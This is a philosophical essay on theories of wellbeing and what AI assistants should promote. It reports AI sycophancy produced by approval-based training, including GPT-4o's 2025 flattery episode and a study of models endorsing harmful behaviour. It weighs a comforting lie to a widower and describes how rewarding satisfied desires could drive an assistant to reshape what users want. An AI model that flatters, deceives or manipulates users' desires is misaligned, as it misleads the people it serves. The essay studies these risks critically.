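The truth-adjusted theory's answer about the machine is also less simple than it seems. If false pleasures count for a quarter as much as true ones, and every pleasure in the machine is false, plugging in is better for you only if the machine is more than four times as pleasant as real life. But some pleasures in the machine are not false. Someone floating in the tank who is pleased to feel warm really does feel warm. The theory would reduce the value of an imaginary friendship but not of an endless massage, and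 that isn't the distinction most people have in mind when they refuse the machine.

### Does hedonism now explain too much?

A hedonist who recognizes many kinds of pleasure could find one to fit almost any choice. If the student chooses the famous hospital, the hedonist can say that she must have expected a higher pleasure or been pleased to be there, and if she chooses the other one, that she must have expected to enjoy her days more. Critics can fairly complain that we learn nothing from a theory that fits every choice.

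The complaint doesn't apply to hedonism about wellbeing itself, which doesn't predict what people will choose. But hedonism still has consequences that many people reject. The plain attitudinal theory implies that the deceived businessman is no worse off than the respected man, and Railton's objective hedonism implies that the violinist chose the worse life for herself.

The complaint does apply to a hedonist who decides what counts as pleasure by looking at what people chose. By that test, even the father who died to send his sons to college chose the more pleasant option for himself. Mill comes close to this when he says that someone who once loved poetry and now prefers drinking either gave in to temptation or had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure. He doubts that anyone still capable of both has ever calmly preferred the lower. Unless we can tell that a person has lost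 the capacity without looking at what they prefer, no preference for drinking could count against Mill's view.

Defining pleasure as any experience that is good for people would be just as empty. According to Crisp, Bentham counted any experience that makes someone better off as a pleasure. If that were a definition, hedonism would mean only that experiences that are good for people are good for them, and that nothing outside experience is good for them.

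The adjusted theories could become empty in a similar way. Feldman argues that some views philosophers usually consider rivals to hedonism are equivalent to forms of it. The reviewer finds that Feldman's adjustments can closely match even the verdicts of G. E. Moore, one of hedonism's best-known critics. If a hedonist can adjust the theory after each counterexample, its agreement with our judgements about cases is no evidence for it.

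Hedonists can avoid this by saying what counts as pleasure, and how much it counts, before they look at the choice. For the medical students, that would mean asking how much they would enjoy each day at each hospital, how pleased they would be to work there, and how long the enjoyment and the pleasure would last. If the famous hospital offered more pleasure overall to the students who chose it, hedonists would have explained their choices. If it offered less and the students still wanted it, hedonists would have to say that they chose what was worse for them.

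Heathwood's own theory of pleasure makes the first result much more likely. He holds that being pleased that something is so is just wanting it for its own sake and believing that you have it. The theory still allows that people can get what they wanted without pleasure, because the want can disappear when they get it. Heathwood once craved a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, took one bite and wanted to spit it out, so he got no pleasure from it. But if the student still wants prestige when she has it, she gains some pleasure by definition, even if it doesn't make up for the long shifts.

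This lets a hedonist agree that prestige is good for her in one respect, but a desire theorist can agree for the same reason. Heathwood accepts that the most plausible forms of hedonism and desire theory are then the same theory. The remaining disagreement is with people who think she could benefit from prestige she didn't know she had.

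## What should an AI system promote under each reading of the evidence?

Suppose the worker asks an AI assistant whether to leave her $80,000 job for the tiring $140,000 one. She is inclined to take the new job, although she expects to be less happy in it. She may be making a mistake, doing it for someone else, or pursuing something that is good for her apart from any happiness it brings. An assistant meant to serve her wellbeing should respond differently in each case.

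### What assistants learn from approval

Developers train assistants partly by having raters compare several answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Training then makes similar answers more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with computer code. The method targets a kind of expressed preference, but between answers rather than lives. The worker might prefer a reply that praises her ambition to one that asks how she copes without sleep. That preference is very weak evidence of which job she would want if she understood both, so even a desire theorist has little reason to treat her approval as a measure of her wellbeing.

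A developer aiming at her later happiness would have to find out how she felt after a year or two in the job she chose, and reward the kind of advice that tended to make people happier. A developer aiming at wider wellbeing would also have to ask about things like her friendships and achievements, and decide how much each counts. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* collecting long-term records of people's emotional lives so that systems can learn to support lasting wellbeing.

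Approval is much easier to collect than evidence about the effects of advice. Anderson and colleagues explain that these effects appear late, if anyone observes them at all, and are hard to trace back to a particular reply. Companies also have a commercial reason to make each conversation enjoyable, because people who enjoy it come back.

Developers also use training signals other than approval. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses a written statement of values to generate training data for its Claude models and to rank their responses. But a small change in how much approval counts can have a large effect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o using an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that the model became excessively flattering, although OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged this.

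### If she is making a mistake

The assistant should first check the worker's forecast. She already knows that she will be less happy, but if figures for people in similar jobs suggest a bigger loss than she expects, the assistant should tell her. If she then turns the job down, the assistant has helped her by her own standards.

Suppose she accepts the figures and still wants the job. A developer who thinks people give too much weight to salaries might design the assistant to put her later happiness above her stated wish. It could recommend the quieter job, or describe the new job's drawbacks more vividly than its attractions. This would be reasonable if she had told it that she always regrets chasing money and asked it to argue with her.

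If she hasn't asked for this and isn't making a mistake, the assistant is paternalistically steering her away from a life she has good reason to want, perhaps without her noticing. A friend with the same prejudice against demanding jobs could mislead only a few people, but a popular assistant could push millions in the same direction.

### If she is doing it for someone else

Now suppose she wants the money for her daughter's education. The assistant should help her, for example by working out whether the extra salary will cover the fees after tax. It can also look for ways to make the sacrifice smaller, such as a scholarship or a later starting time.

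Suppose the developer contacts the mother a year later and uses her answers in training. Her happiness has fallen from 7 to 6, but she says she would make the same choice again. The developer should not record this as a gain in her own welfare, because the assistant may then learn to encourage sacrifices, even from people who are already giving up too much, such as an exhausted woman caring for her parents. Recording a loss for the mother and a gain for the daughter would avoid this.

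If the worker isn't really acting for her daughter, an assistant that assumes she is will neglect the harm to the worker. It may treat her lost sleep as justified by a good cause when nobody benefits from it. Her daughter may already have a scholarship, or may prefer to have her mother at home in the evenings. The assistant can ask the worker whether she would still want the job if someone else paid the fees.

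### If something other than happiness is good for her

Perhaps she wants the job because she would be in charge of designing a bridge, and that achievement would be good for her in itself. Suppose her happiness would be worth 7 units a year in the old job and 6 in the new one, and the achievement would be worth another 2. The new job would then be better for her by 8 to 7, and an assistant that tried to maximise her happiness would harm her by advising her to stay in the old one.

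The developer might never discover the problem. If she took the advice, a follow-up survey would show that she was happier than people who had taken jobs like the one she turned down. This would seem to confirm that the assistant had advised her well, because the survey would not measure what she had lost.

If hedonism is true, though, an assistant that treats the worker's ambition as a guide to her good defers to her mistake, helping her choose a worse life and counting this as a success. Developers may be tempted to build such an assistant, because people like advisers who agree with them. Even if achievement is good for people, the worker can be wrong about how much of it this job offers, so the assistant should still ask whether she would spend her time designing the bridge or attending meetings about it.

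### Do people like advice that is bad for them?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the effects of flattery by AI assistants. They compared how 11 AI models and people responded to requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

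The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people spent eight turns talking with an AI model about a real conflict from their lives. The table compares people whose behaviour was endorsed with those whose behaviour was criticised.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
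|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

People rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments that varied the tone or used a live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Some called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". If developers train on ratings like these, they will tend to get models that flatter people.

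The title mentions dependence, but the experiments measured whether people intended to come back, which is only a first step towards it. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure wellbeing either. Someone who feels sure they were right may be content, at least for a while, so a hedonist couldn't conclude from these results alone that flattery is bad for the people who receive it.

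The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If the worker has a daughter, for example, an assistant that praises her for providing for the girl may never ask what the girl wants.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, did measure wellbeing. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies as a control. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed career advice less often than health advice (65% against 73%), but they followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

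The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and other aspects of wellbeing into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the groups did not clearly differ. People who followed the advice had improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been ready to make a change anyway.

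People often follow an assistant's advice without feeling better for long, which is a good reason not to treat following advice as evidence that the advice was good. But Luettgau and colleagues tested one short conversation with a model from May 2024, and a few weeks is too soon to judge a new career. The wellbeing score would also miss any benefit that didn't affect people's feelings or their opinions of their lives. If achievement is good for a person in itself, someone could benefit from excellent career advice without her score improving.

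*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when its reasons were bad. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried about paternalism, but a system with a mistaken theory of wellbeing could still give persuasive reasons.

### Proposals for assistants that serve wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would also choose the assistant's role. As a "concierge", it would draft the worker's acceptance letter. As a "collaborator", it would think through the decision with her, and as a "coach", it would challenge her reasons for wanting a job she expects to enjoy less. It would explain any disagreement briefly, and she could overrule it.

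To train such a mode, developers could score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's perspective. They could also train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out for the user. The most expensive method is to wait for the results and compare whole conversations, preferring those that lead to less regret or greater clarity. In the proposal's example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. Each comforting reply seems harmless, but over several weeks the replies may keep the person from facing the truth.

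Anderson and colleagues don't commit to any theory of wellbeing, but a developer who uses their measures can't stay entirely neutral. One questionnaire they suggest, the Satisfaction with Life Scale, suits the theory that wellbeing is life satisfaction. Another, the PERMA Profiler, is closer to an objective list theory because it covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion. Measuring progress towards the user's goals fits a desire theory. The choice of measure would affect the advice. An assistant trained on life satisfaction, for example, would tend to discourage some medical students from choosing the prestigious hospitals they wanted.

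It is also unclear who would use the mode. People who mistake flattery for objectivity may see no reason to switch to an assistant that challenges them.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes more broadly that AI systems should actively support human flourishing while remaining safe. It argues that work on AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can avoid every listed harm without doing people much good. Flourishing here includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

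Laukkonen and colleagues also want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing involves. Some users may want an assistant that simply follows instructions, while others may ask for one that holds them to their long-term aims. The paper calls the latter "consented guidance" and contrasts it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces those aims. Under consented guidance, the assistant could remind the worker of her plan to sleep more only if she had asked it to.

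This protects her from paternalism better than a fixed happiness target would. But it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if her long-term aims are mistaken. A hedonist would say that someone who authorises an assistant to make her famous, no matter what she has to give up, has consented to guidance that is bad for her.

### What the developers' documents aim at

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, gives some weight to the possibility that what people want now is bad for them. Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude's constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety* quotes its aim of supporting "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". This aim separates what is good for users from what they want at the moment, so it leans towards treating some choices as errors. But it doesn't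 make happiness the standard. "Flourishing" usually means more than feeling good, so Claude could support the worker's ambition on the grounds that a demanding career is part of a flourishing life.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on people's own choices. Its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, aimed in 2025 to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as saying that faithfulness involves "helping people pursue what matters to them".

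*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a situation much like the worker's. The passage warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can point out that a user may regret an angry email, or that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments", but it leaves the decision to the user.

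The angry email is an ordinary error, but the remark about deeper commitments suggests that people can have good reasons to choose something less pleasant. That doesn't make the harder choice better for them, because something can matter to a person without making their life go better. The worker's deepest commitment, for example, may be to her daughter. OpenAI can therefore tell its models to help her without deciding whether she benefits.

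These statements describe what the companies want, but a model can depart from them, as GPT-4o did when it flattered users in 2025. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### Should a developer choose a theory of the good life?

Many people will object that a company shouldn't decide what makes its users' lives go well. Philosophers haven't settled the question, and users include monks, hedonists and ambitious surgeons. More than a billion people use AI systems each month, so a company that trained its assistant on one theory could influence how a large part of humanity lives, even though no one voted for it.

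Anderson and colleagues accept that the concern is real, but reply that people would choose the mode, see reasons for its advice and be free to leave it. They admit that some paternalism would remain, since the default setting and even the names of the modes can steer people. A user who picks "coach" has agreed to be challenged, but she may not agree with the developer about what she should aim for.

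A developer who goes back to promoting approval is still deciding what to promote, because promoting approval means putting the worker's reaction to tonight's answer ahead of how she will feel next year and what she wants from her life. A developer could give several theories some weight, but would then have to choose the weights.

The objection is stronger against hidden training targets than against advice. If an assistant tells the worker that she will miss her sleep, she can reply that she cares more about the bridge, but she can't argue with a scoring rule she doesn't know about. Anderson and colleagues therefore ask providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for. If a mode is trained to raise life satisfaction, a medical student who cares about prestige should be able to find that out before asking it which hospital to choose.

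## How could an AI system act when theories of wellbeing disagree?

A widower lets an AI assistant read his late wife's emails so it can close her accounts. The emails show that she once had an affair. A month later he asks the assistant whether she was ever unfaithful. It could tell him a comforting lie, tell him the truth bluntly, or first ask what he wants to know.

A hedonist will favour telling the user the falsehood if he is unlikely to find out. A desire theorist will ask whether the user really wants the answer, and an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good will favour the truth. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can be well or badly off, concedes that we may never know whether hedonism is right, but the assistant still has to reply.

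Most methods for choosing under uncertainty about wellbeing come from moral philosophy, where people are unsure which acts are right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that we also need such methods for choices about our own wellbeing. They imagine Charlie, who is fairly sure of hedonism but gives some credence to an objective-list theory. Plugging into an experience machine would make his life only slightly more pleasant, and he would lose real friendships and achievements. They think this would be too risky for Charlie, even if hedonism is true.

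### From credences to an answer

Suppose the developer has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.4 in hedonism, 0.35 in desire theory and 0.25 in an objective-list theory. The table shows how good each reply would be for the widower according to each theory. All the numbers are invented.

| Theory | Credence | Comforting falsehood | Blunt truth | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
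| Desire theory | 0.35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Objective list | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The simplest method is to follow the most probable theory. Here that is hedonism, so the assistant lies, although the developer has a credence of 0.6 in theories that rank lying last. The result also depends on how the developer counts theories. If the developer splits hedonism into Bentham's version and Feldman's attitudinal version, with a credence of 0.2 in each, desire theory becomes the most probable theory and the assistant asks first, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the widower or about wellbeing.

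An AI system can avoid the counting problem by choosing the reply that is most likely to be best. It would then choose the falsehood, which has a 0.4 probability of being best however finely we divide hedonism. But this method doesn't account for how much is at stake. The system would still choose the falsehood if that reply were only slightly better according to hedonism and disastrous according to the other theories.

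MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to maximise expected value when theories share a scale. We multiply each reply's score on a theory by the credence in that theory, then add the results:

expected value = Σ (credence × score)

Asking first scores 0.4 × 50 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 25.5. Telling the truth scores 4.6 and lying scores 40, so the assistant lies.

The falsehood wins only because the hedonist scores run to 100 and the others to 10. If we rescale the scores so that each theory gives 0 to the worst reply and 1 to the best, asking first gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.75, the truth gets 0.46 and the falsehood gets 0.40. Rescaling changes which reply scores highest, even though the evidence and the credences stay the same. If the other two scales still run to 10, the falsehood beats asking first only when the top of the hedonist scale is above 27.5.

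### Choosing a scale

Ted Lockhart defended a similar rescaling as a fair way for theories to compete, like giving every voter an equal vote. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with a limit on how bad things can get, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If the worst act on each theory counts as equally bad, lying is as bad on the second theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the first, so she must tell the murderer the truth.

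They propose instead giving each theory the same spread of scores, by subtracting the theory's average from each of its scores and dividing by the standard deviation. They recommend the Borda count when theories provide only rankings. In this method, a reply gets one point for each reply that a theory ranks below it, weighted by the credence in that theory.

| Method | Comforting falsehood | Blunt truth | Asking first |
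|---|---|---|---|
| Raw expected value | 40 | 4.6 | 25.5 |
| Rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Equal spread | −0.31 | −0.20 | 0.51 |
| Borda count | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.35 |

Asking first wins on all three alternatives to the raw scores, but rescaling can make the result depend on an option nobody would choose. Suppose the assistant could also tell a series of lies that would turn the widower against his friends, which scores 50 on hedonism and −90 on the other two theories. This option stretches those two scales so far that the original replies score almost the same on them. On the 0-to-1 scale, the original falsehood now beats asking first by 0.94 to 0.80, so the assistant would tell it only because the terrible option was added.

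MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own method can behave like this. Scaling each theory across every conceivable option would prevent it, but nobody could carry out that calculation. They tentatively favour scaling across the available options.

### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid the need for a common scale by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Here there would be 40 hedonists, 35 desire theorists and 25 list theorists. The delegates can make deals before they vote, and believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

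If all the delegates vote for their favourite reply, the falsehood has a 40% chance of being chosen, asking first 35% and the truth 25%. On their own scores, the hedonists can expect 57.5, the desire theorists 5 and the list theorists 5.3. Suppose half the hedonists and all the list theorists agree to switch to asking first. Asking first then has an 80% chance and the falsehood 20%. The hedonists can expect 60, the desire theorists 8 and the list theorists 6.4. All three groups gain from the deal without having to compare a unit of pleasure with a unit of knowledge.

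Newberry and Ord then have the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. This keeps the incentive to compromise without the risk of an outcome that hardly any delegate supports. The widower's assistant asks first, because that option wins by 80 votes to 20.

Voting can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose the list theorists ranked asking first below even the falsehood, because it encourages people to settle for ignorance. In pairwise votes without deals, the falsehood would beat asking first by 65 to 35, asking first would beat the truth by 75 to 25, and the truth would beat the falsehood by 60 to 40. The assistant's reply would then depend on which two options it compared.

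Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a problem for methods that avoid comparing theories. Suppose an assistant is evenly split between two theories and expects evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory gains, the assistant will then choose between an option worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. If it follows the more probable theory, it will always refuse the compromise. Whichever theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the evidence will favour it, so refusing has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on both theories, compared with 4 for accepting the compromise.

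In 2014, Gustafsson defended following the most probable theory, but now rejects that approach. Similar cases arise for the Borda count and for equalising the spread. Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that is worse than another series on every theory.

### Can we compare theories of wellbeing?

These problems would matter less if we could put the theories on a common scale. Sceptics say we can't, because a theory doesn't specify how its units convert into another theory's. A hedonist can say that one pleasure is twice as good as another, but multiplying all the hedonist scores by ten changes nothing that hedonism implies. The choice between 100 and 10 in the widower's case could be arbitrary for the same reason.

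Some comparisons seem easy, however. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between hedonism and the view that only self-realisation makes a life good. She can live a decadent life, a life of secluded study with almost no pleasure, or a middle path on which she gives up just one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. It seems clear that she should take the middle path. But to judge that, we have to assume that one cocktail doesn't matter more than a lifetime of self-realisation, which is a rough comparison between the theories.

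Comparison is also easier when theories overlap. If a list theorist agrees with hedonists about the value of pleasure and adds knowledge to the list, pleasure can be the common measure. The truth is then better for the widower only if knowing about the affair is worth more than the 100 units of pleasure he would lose. But another list theorist might think hedonists overrate pleasure, and value it a tenth as much as they do. MacAskill and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the view that animals matter as much as people, which could mean that animals matter more than we thought or that people matter less. They treat the two readings as separate theories, and a developer would likewise need a credence in each version of the list theory. Desire theories are harder to compare with hedonism, because they count pleasure only to the extent that someone wants it.

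Sometimes we don't need a scale. As in the freebie problem, a possible benefit with no downside is worth taking, so an assistant can send someone home past beautiful buildings even if he doesn't enjoy them. But if that route adds ten minutes of boredom, the assistant needs a scale again.

### Where would the credences come from?

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) describe an approach in which the credence in a moral theory represents the share of people who support it. This may be a fair way to settle a public disagreement, but it is a poor way to find out what is good for the widower. If 40% of people were hedonists, it wouldn't follow that hedonism had a 40% chance of being true.

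Szabo and Modgil also want credences to vary with the circumstances. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country must choose between saving an unconscious patient and saving a store of insulin that could save many more people if the blockade continues. The robot can't reliably predict whether it will continue, so Szabo and Modgil give utilitarianism less weight in judging the option of saving the insulin.

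It seems better to put that doubt into the scores, because an assistant that can't tell how upset the widower will be has learned nothing about whether hedonism is true. Szabo and Modgil show that changing the credences from one option to another can also produce strange results. Suppose one option scores 10 and 2 on two theories, and another scores 9 and 1. The first is better on both. But if the credences are 0.1 and 0.9 for the first option and 0.5 each for the second, the second has the higher expected score, 5 to 2.8. They compare this to a well-known statistical paradox and don't think it is necessarily a fault. An assistant would still find it hard to justify advice that was worse for someone on every theory.

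The weights that happiness, purpose and status had in the Cornell students' choices can't supply credences either, because they measure how much people care about something, not how likely a theory is to be true. Someone who was certain that pleasure and knowledge mattered equally would give each a weight of one half, but would have no credence in hedonism. Survey weights are more useful for estimating a desire theorist's scores, because they are evidence of what people want. Objective-list theorists could use them only if they trusted choices as a guide to what is good for people, which again relies on premise 4 of the argument from choice.

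That leaves the philosophical arguments, which support at best a rough range of credences, though that may be enough. If the other two theories keep their relative shares, asking the widower first remains the best reply on the 0-to-1 scale unless the credence in hedonism rises above about 0.65.

### Language models as judges and delegates

Researchers have begun to give parts of this work to language models, though mostly for theories of right and wrong. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use a model to score actions from five ethical outlooks, then use the combined scores to fine-tune an agent. *MoralReason* (2025) starts from 680 ambiguous scenarios and trains models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics to new cases.

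A developer could similarly train one model to argue as a hedonist and another as a desire theorist, and let them bargain. But *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) reports that some models represent particular moral theories inadequately or with a skew. If the hedonist model confused happiness with bodily pleasure, its 40 votes in the parliament would go to bodily pleasure instead of happiness.

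Models may also be too decisive. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) found that most models were uncertain in highly ambiguous scenarios, but some clearly preferred one action. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models expressed indecision much less often than people. A model with this tendency might tell the widower the truth or a lie when it should have asked him a question.

*MET* (2026) has a model select how to handle moral uncertainty in each situation. Its options include reasoning within one theory, choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. In the widower's case, the choice of method would determine what the model does, because the most probable answer is the falsehood and the least harmful one is probably to ask first. A developer who lets the model choose the method is therefore also letting it decide how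 to act.

### Doing without the calculation

An assistant could look for options that are acceptable under every theory. Asking the widower first is the best reply under desire theory and gets 8 out of 10 on the objective list, but under hedonism it does half as well as the falsehood. Such options are common because the theories often agree in practice. The Happier Lives Institute points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on all plausible theories. An assistant can therefore help a lonely user make friends without knowing which theory is true.

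The approach can fail in practice, though. If the assistant replies "Are you sure you want to know?", the widower will guess the answer. Before it read the emails, the assistant should have asked him what he wanted to hear about.

A compromise can also be mediocre. If one option scores 10 and 1 on two equally likely theories, another scores 1 and 10, and a third scores 5 on both, the third has an expected value of 5, compared with 5.5 for each of the others. Newberry and Ord consider their parliament's ability to choose such compromises an advantage. This caution makes sense for a popular assistant, which would otherwise repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

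An AI assistant dividing up time or money can allot a share to what each theory recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who split their gifts between charities in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend them, much as some large philanthropists already do. An assistant could plan a user's free evenings this way, but it can't divide a decision such as whether to lie to a widower.

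Developers could also let users set the aim, as with the roles that Anderson and colleagues propose and the consented guidance that Laukkonen and colleagues favour. This doesn't require adopting desire theory. A developer can respect the widower's choice because it is his to make, while allowing that it may be bad for him.

Finally, a developer can rule out some replies whatever their scores. A rule against deceiving people would remove the falsehood, which is the option that made the choice of scale so important. Asking first then beats the truth on both the raw and the rescaled scores. Even on the raw scores, the truth would win only if we multiplied the objective-list scores by more than 40. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) offers a more general version, in which a planner ranks moral theories and always gives priority to the higher-ranked ones.

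Hedonists can also support a rule against lying, because people have little reason to be reassured by an assistant that would say the same thing if it were false. But if someone with an hour to live asked whether their child survived the crash, the rule would prevent the assistant from telling the comforting lie that many people would tell.

### Changing what people want

Suppose that over several months the assistant teaches the widower to want comfort more than truth. On desire theory, the falsehood might now score 10, asking first 6 and the truth 0. With the same credences and the 0-to-1 scale, the falsehood beats asking first by 0.75 to 0.61. The assistant has raised the falsehood's score by changing what the widower wants.

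If changing people's desires is easier than satisfying them, training that rewards satisfied desires will tend to favour behaviour that changes them, even if the system doesn't plan this. Michael Plant worried that people could make their own lives go perfectly by adopting easy standards, and the system would then be doing this for them.

Silverstein's smokers craved cigarettes only because of an added chemical, and they seemed to gain nothing by satisfying the craving. This is a problem for a simple desire theory, which says that people benefit from getting what they want. The same problem would arise if an AI assistant taught people to crave its reassurance and then supplied it.

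A developer could count only the desires people had before they used the assistant, but then the assistant would get no credit for introducing someone to jazz. Parfit suggested counting only what people want for their lives as a whole. This would exclude most cravings, but months of conversation could change those wider aims too. A more promising test is whether the person would have agreed to the change beforehand, knowing how it would come about, and still approves of it afterwards. The widower might have accepted help to stop dwelling on his marriage, but not a gradual effort to make him indifferent to the truth.

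Hedonism offers no protection against changing what the widower wants, since a hedonist has no objection if the change leaves the widower happier. Giving weight to other theories offers some, because the change doesn't give him any knowledge, but in this example a credence of 0.25 in the objective list theory wasn't enough to stop the lie.

Credences based on public opinion could be influenced in the same way. If an assistant persuaded enough of its users that only comfort matters, the credence in hedonism would rise, and comforting lies would score higher for everyone.
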